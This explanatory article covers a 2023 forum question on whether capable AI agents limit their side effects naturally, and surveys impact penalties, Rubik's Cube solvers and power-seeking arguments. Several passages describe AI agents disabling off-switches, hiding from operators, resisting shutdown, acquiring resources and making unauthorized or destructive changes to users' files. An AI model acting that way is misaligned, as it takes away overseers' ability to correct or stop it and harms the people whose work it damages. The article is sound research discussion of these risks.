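# tailcalled on natural impact regularization and low-impact AI by default

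## Impact penalties and the question tailcalled asked

Natural impact regularization is the idea that a capable AI system might limit its own side effects without any designed penalty, because a step that disrupts too much is useless to the larger plan it serves. In December 2023 tailcalled, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, put it to readers of the forum LessWrong under the title *Could there be “natural impact regularization” or “impact regularization by default”?*

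In machine learning, regularization means adding a term to a model's objective to discourage extreme solutions. In impact regularization, the designer adds a penalty to an AI's objective for how much the AI changes the world. Most of the research on such penalties dates from 2016 to 2021, and it ran into obstacles that might be avoided if a limit on impact arose on its own.

### Why designers wanted a penalty

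In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent's objective does not require. In her example, an agent has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. If the reward depends only on reaching the far side quickly, the agent takes the straight path and breaks the vase, which it could have walked around.

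The designer could add a rule about the vase, but would then need one for the lamp, the cat and everything else in the house. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the designer's intended reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task. Designers can usually write the first part, but they are much more likely to leave something out of the second, which has to cover everything that should stay as it is. Since people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, a general penalty on change can serve as a rough substitute for the second part. Krakovna called this a minimalistic kind of value alignment, in which an agent with a poor grasp of what people want might at least not turn the Earth into paperclips.

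Most proposals fit one general form:

R = R_spec − λ · d(state, baseline)

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, and R is the reward the agent pursues. The state is the condition of the world at a given moment. The baseline is the state that some default course of action, usually the agent doing nothing, would have produced. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily that distance counts.

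Some invented numbers show how λ determines the outcome. Suppose the straight path through the vase earns 10 points and has a deviation of 5. The slower detour earns 8 points and has a deviation of 1 because it rumples a rug. Standing still earns 0 points and has a deviation of 0.

| Plan | Score | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 10 − 5λ | 9.5 | 5 | −40 |
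| Around the vase | 8 − λ | 7.9 | 7 | −2 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent breaks the vase when λ is below 0.5, goes around it when λ is between 0.5 and 8, and does not move when λ is above 8.

### Attainable utility preservation

The formula doesn't specify what d should measure. Krakovna and her colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes the agent for putting states of the world out of reach. Breaking a vase puts every future with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty is large. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) extended the idea from states to goals and called the result attainable utility preservation, or AUP.

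They began from the fact that designers correct a faulty reward after seeing what goes wrong. Correction comes too late if the agent has already smashed the equipment, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue the right goal, whatever that turns out to be. Nobody knows that goal in advance. AUP therefore tracks the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, the auxiliary rewards R₁ to R_N:

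PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward under Rᵢ, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. ∅ stands for doing nothing. SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), and dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

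The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If it applied only to losses, an agent that foresaw its own shutdown could hide from its operators without penalty, since staying switched on increases its ability to achieve almost any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small grid worlds, where an agent could wedge a crate into a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. They drew the auxiliary rewards at random, so none described crates or people, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behavior. One version failed the off-switch test because it learned without a model of its world, and the effect of disabling the switch came too late for a one-step comparison to detect. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) scaled the method to large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells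 that live and die by fixed rules. A single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects in these worlds.

### The known difficulties

Choosing the baseline is hard. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this problem, but inaction is not always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, which would crash if it did nothing. They also note that in chaotic environments, any action eventually leads to a world far from the baseline. The agent then either does nothing or, if λ is low enough to let it act, is penalized too little for real damage.

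Using inaction as the baseline can also lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects, even the wanted ones. Suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues prevented this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna at first favored that solution but later changed her mind. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, but under a stepwise baseline the open door has already become the default, so closing it counts as a deviation.

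Clinginess is the tendency of a penalized agent to prevent changes that other people make. Krakovna, who calls it interference, built a test in which a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. When the baseline is the starting state, the agent pushes the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, because a world without sushi offers fewer options. An inaction baseline removes this motive, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but in its plain form it also brings back the vase problem.

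The agent's behavior also depends on λ. In the invented room, a wide range of values sends the agent around the vase. If the detour does more damage, so that its deviation is 4 instead of 1, that range disappears, and the agent breaks the vase when λ is below 2 and stands still when it is above 2. Lindner and colleagues warn that if a designer starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps, the agent may go straight from inaction to unsafe behavior. The AUP grid worlds had a similarly sharp cutoff, and agents with λ above 1 never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to do anything else, so PENALTY equaled SCALE and success was worth 1 − λ.

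Tuning cannot fix a measure that counts the wrong changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of oxygen. Krakovna thought it probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. In an example of Stuart Armstrong's, whether it matters that an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool depends on whether anyone cared about that particular water. Krakovna thought designers could still build some information about preferences into the measure. But impact penalties had been attractive because they might be easier than teaching an AI human values, and she was unsure how much of that advantage would remain.

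### Impact penalties in 2025 and 2026

The agents in this early work were small reinforcement learners in toy worlds. The 2025 position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* argued that existing measures were still confined to fairly simple environments, because they require an observable state and advanced agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe. Some research continues the early approach. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, kept the stepwise baseline and penalized only changes for the worse.

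*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes AUP in a design that gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing its task. Nayebi also rewrote the penalty in terms of the agent's beliefs, so it no longer requires a fully visible world.

The closest descendant for language-model agents comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They kept the shape of the AUP penalty but replaced the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple heuristics. The penalty on an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious default. They also stopped treating λ as fixed:

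λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step t, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. λ rises after a violation and falls after safe steps, and the long-run rate of harm settles at or below α. On software-repair tasks, weaker overseers kept the rate of harm from a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent near the target. This solves much of the problem of setting λ, provided that someone can detect the harm when it happens and that the default action is safe.

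Other recent work penalizes particular acts without defining impact in general. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained language-model agents on the outcome of a task minus a penalty for each bad action that a fixed set of rules could detect, such as a destructive shell command. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was statistically unchanged, but it was only about 10 percent to begin with. When they trained on the penalty alone, success dropped to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap, and it matches the right-hand column of the table above. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a reward that discourages agents from using powerful tools before trying ordinary ones.

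Developers also use plain-language instructions to limit side effects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, tells the assistant to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and gives the example of archiving old emails instead of deleting them.

None of this has made side effects rare. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers on language-model agents have mostly studied side effects in evaluation and seldom in training. In one evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. A program compared every change the agent made with the changes the user had authorized. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of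 this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked the user. Without those requests, the share among successful runs was 4.1 percent. Models with almost the same success rate differed widely in their side effects, so being good at the task was not enough to prevent them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 reports of incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. In 42 percent of them, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

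### The post of 1 December 2023

tailcalled wrote for readers who already knew the vocabulary of alignment research. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals, the goals they pursue for their own sake, would pursue many of the same subgoals, such as gaining resources. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal its designers trained it on. Inner alignment is agreement between those two goals. A natural abstraction is a way of summarizing the world that many different minds would arrive at. Corrigibility, which enters the discussion later, is an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nayebi, following earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues, spells it out as five requirements: the agent shuts down when asked, does not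 prevent its shutdown, does not bring it about, builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

tailcalled published the post on 1 December 2023, according to LessWrong's *Impact Regularization* topic page. It uses the site's question format, which allows answers as well as comments. The post has six short paragraphs and a footnote, and it includes no formal model or experiment.

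The post begins with a general-purpose search, meaning a problem-solving procedure that takes any goal and can call itself on the subgoals it finds. Using a Rubik's Cube as an example, tailcalled argues that solutions to subgoals will probably be of no use to the larger goal if they "change things too much", so powerful capabilities would have to rely, to some extent, on some sort of impact regularization. tailcalled compares this to elegance in engineering. A bloated tool may be tolerable, but it puts small constraints on all the other decisions in a design, which a minimal tool often avoids. tailcalled also claims that the instrumental incentive is often to find precise ways of influencing the world, rather than the raw force that had been tailcalled's earlier worry. A footnote adds that an agent's limited bandwidth sometimes favors blunter methods. The last paragraph offers "natural inner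 alignment" as another name for natural impact regularization, because capabilities inevitably select for inner alignment. "Natural" means the same there as in natural abstractions: a wide variety of cognitive algorithms would gravitate toward it.

If tailcalled is right, nobody would have to choose a baseline or tune λ, because the agent's own plan would determine which changes were too large. The limit would therefore protect only what the plan depends on. tailcalled acknowledges in the post that natural impact regularization would not guarantee safety, since it still allows deviations that do not interfere with the AI's function. *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes some unauthorized acts of this kind. An agent that answers a customer's email about an outage and then also comments on an internal ticket has done something nobody asked for, but the comment does not make the reply to the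 customer any worse.

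## Why a useful step leaves other work intact, shown on a Rubik's Cube

tailcalled's reason for expecting a natural limit on impact takes up only a few sentences of the post. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A system solves a large problem with a general-purpose search that calls itself on subgoals.
2. A solution to a subgoal is probably useless if it changes so much that the rest of the plan no longer works.
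3. A search that solves large problems well must therefore favor solutions with contained effects.

tailcalled asks the reader to imagine step 1 and hedges step 3 with "to some extent". Most of the weight falls on step 2, and the only support the post offers for it is the Rubik's Cube. Swapping a few pieces does no good if the swap leaves the rest of the cube scrambled. The post names no particular sequence of turns, but people who solve cubes know many that fit.

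### Eight turns that move three corners

A Rubik's Cube has 20 movable pieces, 8 corners and 12 edges. Turning any face moves four of each. Near the end of a solve, when only three corners are still wrong, every turn disturbs pieces that are already right.

The sequence R U R' D R U' R' D' gets around this. R, U and D stand for clockwise quarter turns of the right, upper and bottom faces, and an apostrophe makes the turn counterclockwise. The eight turns move three corners in a cycle and return the other 17 pieces to where they started.

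The sequence depends on its first three turns, R U R'. U alone moves the eight pieces of the top layer. Adding R before it and R' after it changes which eight pieces move, and only one of them is in the bottom layer, at the front right corner. The next turn, D, moves the eight pieces of the bottom layer, so R U R' and D have exactly one position in common. The rest of the sequence undoes R U R' (by R U' R') and then undoes D.

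If the two moves had no position in common, undoing them would restore the whole cube. Because they share one corner, three pieces escape:

- R U R' brings the piece from the top front right into the shared corner. D carries it off before R U' R' can take it home, and D' then returns it to the shared corner.
- The piece that began in the shared corner leaves with R U R' and comes back with R U' R', just in time for D' to move it to the bottom front left.
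- D brings the piece from the bottom front left into the shared corner, and R U' R' carries it up to the top front right.

On the way, the sequence disturbs far more than three pieces. Starting from a solved cube, the number of pieces out of place or twisted after each turn is:

| Turn | R | U | R' | D | R | U' | R' | D' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces displaced | 8 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 18 | 13 | 8 | 3 |

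After the fifth turn, only two pieces are where they belong. The limit in tailcalled's argument therefore applies to the state at the end of a step, since the next step starts from that state. A designed penalty with a stepwise baseline would instead apply to every turn separately. If it penalized displaced pieces, it would count eight for each turn, or 64 in all. Outside a puzzle, the difference matters to people affected while a plan is under way. An agent could take a bridge apart and rebuild it before its own plan needed the bridge again, and the subgoal argument would give it no reason to consider people who wanted to cross in the meantime.

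### Solvers that protect finished work

Computer scientists ran into the same problem four decades before the post. The General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, needed subgoals it could achieve in sequence without ever undoing an earlier one. Korf (1982) pointed out in *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* that nobody knew of such a set for the cube, because every known method breaks up solved pieces at least temporarily. Korf's answer was the macro-operator, a fixed sequence of turns that the program treats as one action. Each macro may disturb solved pieces along the way, but by the end it restores them all and puts one more piece in place.

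With 238 of these macros, the program could solve any of the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions without searching. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, explained that so few are enough because the number of macros is the sum of the possibilities for each piece, while the number of positions is their product. This saving depends on each macro leaving the pieces already placed intact. If placing the tenth piece ruined the first nine, the program would need a separate plan for every combination. This is good evidence for step 2.

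However, Korf's program limits side effects only as far as its plan requires. The macros protect the pieces already solved but can scramble the rest. As the solve goes on, the macros generally get longer, up to sixteen turns in the 1982 version, because there are more pieces to protect.

Allen, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects*, tested whether small effects make search easier. A single turn of a face changes 20 of the 48 stickers that can move, whereas a cycle of three corners changes 9. They used a program to look for sequences of turns that leave as few stickers changed as possible at the end, and added 576 of these sequences to the ordinary turns. A simple search then solved all 100 test cubes, generating about 171,000 positions per cube. With ordinary turns alone, the search solved none of them within two million positions.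 Adding 576 random sequences of the same length didn't help, and left more stickers wrong than the ordinary turns did, so the benefit came from the small effects and not just from combining turns. The test does favor small effects, because the search ranked positions by how many stickers were still wrong, as if each sticker were a separate problem.

The designers of both these programs had asked for contained moves, so DeepCube, a neural network solver, is a better test of whether such moves appear by default. McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules and the solved position and let it train itself. It solved every scrambled cube they tried, in a median of 30 turns. The 14 most common three-turn sequences in its solutions all had the form a b a⁻¹, which means making one turn, making a different turn, then undoing the first,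 as in R U R'. DeepCube also tended to complete a 2×2×2 block in one corner about halfway through, and to come back to that block or a neighboring one after pairing up other pieces.

McAleer and colleagues took the pattern as a sign of intelligence because it lets a solver manipulate particular pieces without affecting others. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. R U R' moves eight pieces, as many as U does, but a different eight. A solver can therefore combine it with other moves to limit the changes to particular pieces, but a count of three-turn runs can't show whether DeepCube was protecting finished work.

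### Capability or limited computation

An optimal Rubik's Cube solver has no need to build up a solution piece by piece, which suggests that capability alone doesn't produce containment. In *God's Number is 20*, Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010) proved that 20 turns are enough to solve any position, counting a half turn as one. Methods that people can memorize typically need more than 40. Korf's macros took 86 on average, and the contained sequences that Allen and colleagues found took 378. A solver that places pieces one at a time keeps using turns to repair what it has already built.

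Korf had already found a sign of this on the smaller 2×2×2 cube. He computed the true distance to the goal from each of its roughly 3.7 million positions and compared it with four obvious measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in the right place. None correlated positively with the true distance. The positions that looked closest to solved were further away than average.

In *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019) counted three-turn runs in solutions from DeepCubeA, DeepCube's successor, and from an optimal solver. In a random sequence of quarter turns, the third turn of a run would undo the first (a b a⁻¹) as often as repeat it (a b a).

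| Solver | a b a⁻¹ | a b a |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCubeA | 13.11% | 8.86% |
| Optimal solver | 9.15% | 9.63% |

DeepCubeA strongly favored undoing, and the optimal solver did not. The two solved the cube about equally well, with DeepCubeA's solutions averaging less than one turn longer. But the optimal solver relied on 182 gigabytes of lookup tables, while DeepCubeA's network took up 0.06 gigabytes. The preference for undoing therefore looks more like a product of limited computation than of skill, though one pair of solvers on one puzzle can't settle the matter.

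tailcalled's later explanation also rests on computation. In early 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell published a related argument about corrigibility, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), and tailcalled joined the discussion below it. tailcalled argued there that plans should be easier to compute when their parts interfere less with one another. The usual mathematical model of an agent that maximizes utility without limit hides this advantage, because it assumes that an oracle does the updating, prediction and optimization. Those are the expensive parts. Another commenter made the cost more concrete. A planner can protect its larger goal by checking every action against it, but when it pursues several subgoals at once, the number of combinations to check explodes. Keeping each subgoal's changes local and reversible makes most of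 the checking unnecessary.

This changes step 3 to the claim that a search with limited computation must favor contained solutions. That claim is easier to defend, since the world is far larger than a cube and no agent can search it exhaustively. It also suggests that the pressure toward contained solutions would weaken wherever an agent had computation to spare. On a problem small enough for it to search completely, a more powerful agent might choose a less contained solution than a weaker one would.

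Step 2 also has a gap, because it assumes that a subgoal describes only part of the world. *Subgoal Search for Complex Reasoning Tasks* describes a program whose subgoals are whole states several steps ahead. A neural network proposes states that look reachable and closer to the solution, and the program searches from one to the next. This shrinks the search on the Rubik's Cube too. Such a subgoal has no side effects, since it specifies where every piece should be. Korf had considered subgoals of the form "get one move closer to the goal" and knew of no way to recognize them without exhaustive search, but a trained network can make a good guess. Outside puzzles, though, nobody can write down a complete state of the world, so subgoals specify only a few things, and those are the cases tailcalled had in mind.

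### A world of weakly connected parts

In the first answer to the post, the same limit comes from the structure of the world, and natural impact regularization follows from natural abstractions. On this view, the universe divides into a hierarchy of subsystems, from molecules to cells to organisms to countries, and a change in one seldom matters much to the others. The immune system may stop a cancerous cell before the person notices. A change of mayor has little effect on the next city's politics and may have none on geopolitics. An agent with a good map of the world will divide it along the same lines, so when it works on one subsystem, it will mostly consider actions whose effects stay inside that subsystem. To spread the effects further, it would have to deliberately coordinate many small disturbances.

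Wentworth, whose research is the main source of the idea of natural abstractions, gave some grounds for this in an interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbors, noise wipes out most information as it spreads, and only information that is passed along almost perfectly still matters far away. So most local changes should fade with distance. But Wentworth also concluded that an agent that wants to influence distant things has to work through the few channels that carry information that far. This weakens the reassurance, because an agent with ambitious goals would look for the actions whose effects don't fade.

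The first answer also assumes that a capable agent's internal organization will mirror the divisions in the world. Wentworth treats that as a substantial claim that still needs support. He distinguishes abstraction, which is mostly about the structure of the world, from modularity inside a trained or evolved system, and he said that researchers do not yet have the right language for modularity.

The explanation fits the Rubik's Cube rather poorly, although the writer of the first answer thought it basically applies, if more abstractly. A single turn moves 40 percent of the movable pieces, so a solver can't work on parts of the cube separately just by making single turns. The solver has to find sequences that leave most pieces where they were, such as an eight-turn sequence that changes only three corners. In the 15-puzzle, by contrast, numbered tiles slide around a 4×4 frame, and Allen and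 colleagues note that each move changes only one tile and the blank space. They add that carelessly chosen sequences tend to have much larger effects, so a planner still has to limit the effects of the whole plan even when each action is local.

Daniel C, another commenter under Wentworth and Lorell's essay, refined the idea by asking when an agent needs to take care at all. General-purpose search works only if the world is modular, because otherwise the agent couldn't pursue one subgoal while ignoring almost everything else. But the agent needs to take care only when its actions can change which things affect which. Most objects influence only what is near them, for example, so moving an object changes what it can influence. Daniel C calls variables such as position "second-order" and concludes that an agent respects other subgoals by preserving these variables.

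Suppose the parts of a large program refer to one another by file name. An agent can rewrite the inside of one file without affecting the other parts, as long as the file still does its job. If the agent renames the file, it may break parts that it never looked at. On Daniel C's account, a capable agent should learn to leave file names alone. Position plays a similar role on the cube, because where a piece sits determines which turns will move it. But the solver is also trying to correct the pieces' positions, so the cube can't show protecting this structure as separate from protecting finished work.

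The only test in the discussion of whether plans really divide this way was an informal one by the commenter Algon, who had read tailcalled's earlier remarks about a natural impact measure. Algon took some instrumental goals, split them repeatedly into subgoals, and checked whether the pieces looked like natural abstractions. They did not, and Algon became more pessimistic. But while writing the comment, Algon decided that the examples were not much evidence and that the idea might be more likely to work than it had seemed. The comment doesn't describe the examples, so it is weak evidence either way.

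### Elegance

tailcalled's comparison with elegance in engineering extends the argument from finished work to decisions that are still open. Suppose someone needs light in a garden shed and installs a diesel generator. The owner can afford it, and the light works. But now the shed needs ventilation and a place to store fuel, and nobody will want to put a bench beside it. A battery lamp would have left all of those choices open.

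Korf's macros can scramble the unsolved pieces without losing any later option, because the table holds a macro for every position in which those pieces might land. When options can run out, a planner has a reason to leave more intact than just its finished work. tailcalled describes this pressure as mild, though, and what counts as elegant depends on the planner. One commenter objected that paving over the world might count as elegant, because it would make the world easier to reason about.

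### Subgoals and inner alignment

The post gives no mechanism for its claim that capabilities select for inner alignment, but the cube example suggests one. When a search calls itself on a subgoal, the new call is in effect a smaller searcher. If that searcher pursued its subgoal at the expense of the larger goal, the whole system would perform badly, and training would tend to remove that arrangement. By 2025 tailcalled considered this line of argument a perfect rebuttal of the worry about mesa-optimizers, though not a route to AI safety.

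Inner alignment normally means that a system pursues the goal it was trained on, but the subgoal argument supports agreement between the system's own goal and the subgoals that serve it. Suppose that developers train a system to keep patients healthy and it ends up pursuing good test results. Its subgoals could each leave the others' work intact, and all of them would serve good test results. A commenter under Wentworth and Lorell's essay similarly argued that an agent will not want to build limbs that resist its control, but that what matters is whether people can build an AI that is itself more like a limb and stays that way as it becomes far more powerful than they are.

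An experiment by Allen and colleagues shows the same gap on the cube. Their program had found its 576 contained sequences without any information about what the finished cube should look like. When they replaced the solved cube with randomly scrambled patterns as the goal, the search reached every pattern using the same sequences, and it generated slightly fewer positions on average than it had for the solved cube.

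## Precise control, limited bandwidth and paving over the world

tailcalled expects capable agents to favor precise methods over raw power in many cases. With a precise method, an agent can push a lot of information into the world to bring about a narrow change.

A Rubik's Cube shows how making a more precise change can take more information. A solver has 12 quarter turns to choose from, so picking one takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits of information. That turn moves eight pieces. The sequence R U R' D R U' R' D' leaves only three pieces moved, but picking its eight turns takes about 28.7 bits. Similarly, someone with a sledgehammer can get through almost any door without knowing anything about the lock, while a key has to match every pin but leaves the door in working order.

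Limited bandwidth, a complication tailcalled raised in a footnote, makes precise control harder. A solver with time for only one turn cannot cycle three corners, however much it knows. An engineer with ten seconds to stop a factory full of machines will cut the main power, because there is no time to shut down each machine properly. tailcalled thought researchers had neglected bandwidth and expected it to become a major topic in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason.

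### Whether capable agents seek power

The worry about raw power that tailcalled was revising comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realization:** certain things would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
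- **Goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful but argues that the leading arguments don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

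tailcalled's argument offers a different reason for restraint. An agent with no scruples might still leave the bank alone if a police investigation would upset the rest of its plans. If it could take the money without upsetting them, only scruples like Thorstad's would hold it back.

The main formal argument for power-seeking comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner, who had earlier helped to develop AUP, and his colleagues. They defined the power an agent has in a state s as:

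POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\*(s) is the total reward the agent could collect from there by acting optimally. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, so an agent has a lot of power when it could do well under many different reward functions.

Turner and his colleagues then compared positions that offer different numbers of options. In one example, an agent can enter either of two rooms, each with several states to move between, or shut down and stay in a single state forever. Some reward functions favor shutdown, but most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states favor a room. The team concluded that optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

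Power in this sense is compatible with precision. Someone with a key to every room in a building has more options than someone with a sledgehammer. Even if tailcalled is right that agents prefer precise methods, they could still want to acquire as many precise means of control as possible.

Thorstad doubts that the theorem predicts much about real agents. The step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering people is only a conjecture, and an agent could seek power in Turner's sense to benefit humanity or save the whales. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep. Dreamland has more states than the rooms, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. So either the danger is easy to remove, or counting options is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

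Thorstad thinks the shuffles are a poor guide too, because training doesn't assign values at random. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. He expects a superintelligent system with reasonable training to have learned at least this much about morality. As evidence from actual models, he cites a response from GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, that it would not give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. This evidence is thin, because a chatbot's answer about an imaginary case reveals little about what an agent would do.

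In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reached a more mixed verdict from his own formal analysis. He found at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thought the claim might have limited predictive use.

### Brittle plans and wider channels

The first person to answer tailcalled's post agreed that bandwidth matters, but expected it to push agents away from precision. This respondent defines bandwidth, which they also call resources, as the longest message an agent can send into its environment in one time step. Three weeks later, Thane Ruthenis described the same bottleneck in *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* (2023). An agent can picture the world it wants but cannot impose it directly, so it has to compress the picture into a plan and send the plan out through its actions.

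To make a large change through a narrow channel, an agent has to start with a small act that sets off successively larger effects. The respondent calls this inferential control. It takes time, and the agent's predictions have to hold throughout, because the agent can do little to steer the effects once they are too large for its channel. If something happens that the agent never considered, the whole plan fails.

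Suppose a plan has 20 links, each of which works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole plan works 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36 percent. Now suppose the agent has enough bandwidth to step in and retry any failed link once, with the same odds. Each link then fails only one time in 400, and the plan works about 95 percent of the time.

A second try only helps if the first one failed by bad luck. If the agent has misunderstood something that every link depends on, it needs a different method, and it can't know in advance which one. The respondent therefore thinks it is more robust for an agent to widen its channel, which in practice means acquiring resources, so that it can deal with an unexpected crisis while it is still happening.

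The respondent links the two approaches to two ways of averaging over possible outcomes. An arithmetic maximizer chooses the option with the highest ordinary average. A geometric maximizer raises each outcome to the power of its probability, multiplies the results, and chooses the option with the highest product. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and is 90 percent sure its model of the world is right. It can stake any amount on the model, doubling the stake if the model is right and losing it otherwise.

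| Stake | Model right (90%) | Model wrong (10%) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 180 | 20 | 164 | 144 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

The arithmetic maximizer bets everything and loses it all one time in ten. The geometric maximizer bets 80 and keeps 20, because a single outcome of zero would make the whole product zero. The respondent thinks an agent that relies on a precise plan bets like the arithmetic maximizer, sacrificing the versions of itself that turn out to live in a world it had thought impossible.

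This weakens the hope that capable agents will have a low impact. An agent that prepares for its plans to fail can't tell what it will need, so almost any resource is worth having. AUP would penalize the agent for acquiring resources, because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. The subgoal argument gives the agent no reason to avoid acquiring them, as long as it can do so without disrupting its own plans.

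However, the objection applies mainly to plans that an agent starts and then leaves alone. A surgeon can be precise without predicting the whole operation, because each cut shows where to make the next one. A commenter under Ruthenis's essay pointed out that an agent may need only a fairly coarse model of the world if it can monitor its progress and keep making corrections. Such an agent can also make up for a narrow channel by taking longer, as a cube solver can use eight turns instead of one. But it must stay able to act until the work is finished, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

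### Staying where predictions hold

Roger Dearnaley, who wrote the second answer, expects an agent's ignorance to limit its impact. He had set out the reasoning earlier that year in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* (2023). Scientists use one model for particles, another for chemistry and others for ecology or economics, and each is reliable only within a range of conditions. Outside that range, an agent faces Knightian uncertainty, which means that it no longer knows the odds of each outcome and can't bet on them sensibly.

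Under Knightian uncertainty, the agent's choices are partly random, and random changes to a well-arranged environment nearly always make it worse. Dearnaley compares this to a multiple-choice test with five options per question, where guessing pulls any higher score down toward 20 percent. He thinks random action in the physical world pulls things toward a wasteland. A cautious agent therefore has to limit its impact to keep the results of its actions within the range where its models hold. Unlike tailcalled's argument, this one doesn't depend on subgoals, so it would apply even to an agent whose plan had only one step.

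In the essay, Dearnaley considered only value learners, AI systems that try to learn what people want while acting on their best current understanding of it. A value learner has to stay within the range of two models, one that predicts what will happen and one that predicts whether people will like it. He confidently predicted that a research-capable AI with a fixed utility function written by people would lead to doom. But in his reply to tailcalled, he suggested that any approximately Bayesian agent, one that updates its beliefs on evidence roughly as probability theory requires, would show the same caution as a value learner.

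An agent that is indifferent to people would have much less reason for caution. If it wants only paperclips, it has to predict what will happen but not whether anyone will like it, and how to melt down cars for steel is well understood. Dearnaley's comparison with the test also undermines his argument here. A city contains few paperclips compared with what the agent wants, so by the agent's standards the city already scores close to what guessing would get. Random damage would do little harm to the agent's goal unless it hit something the agent needed, such as its own factories.

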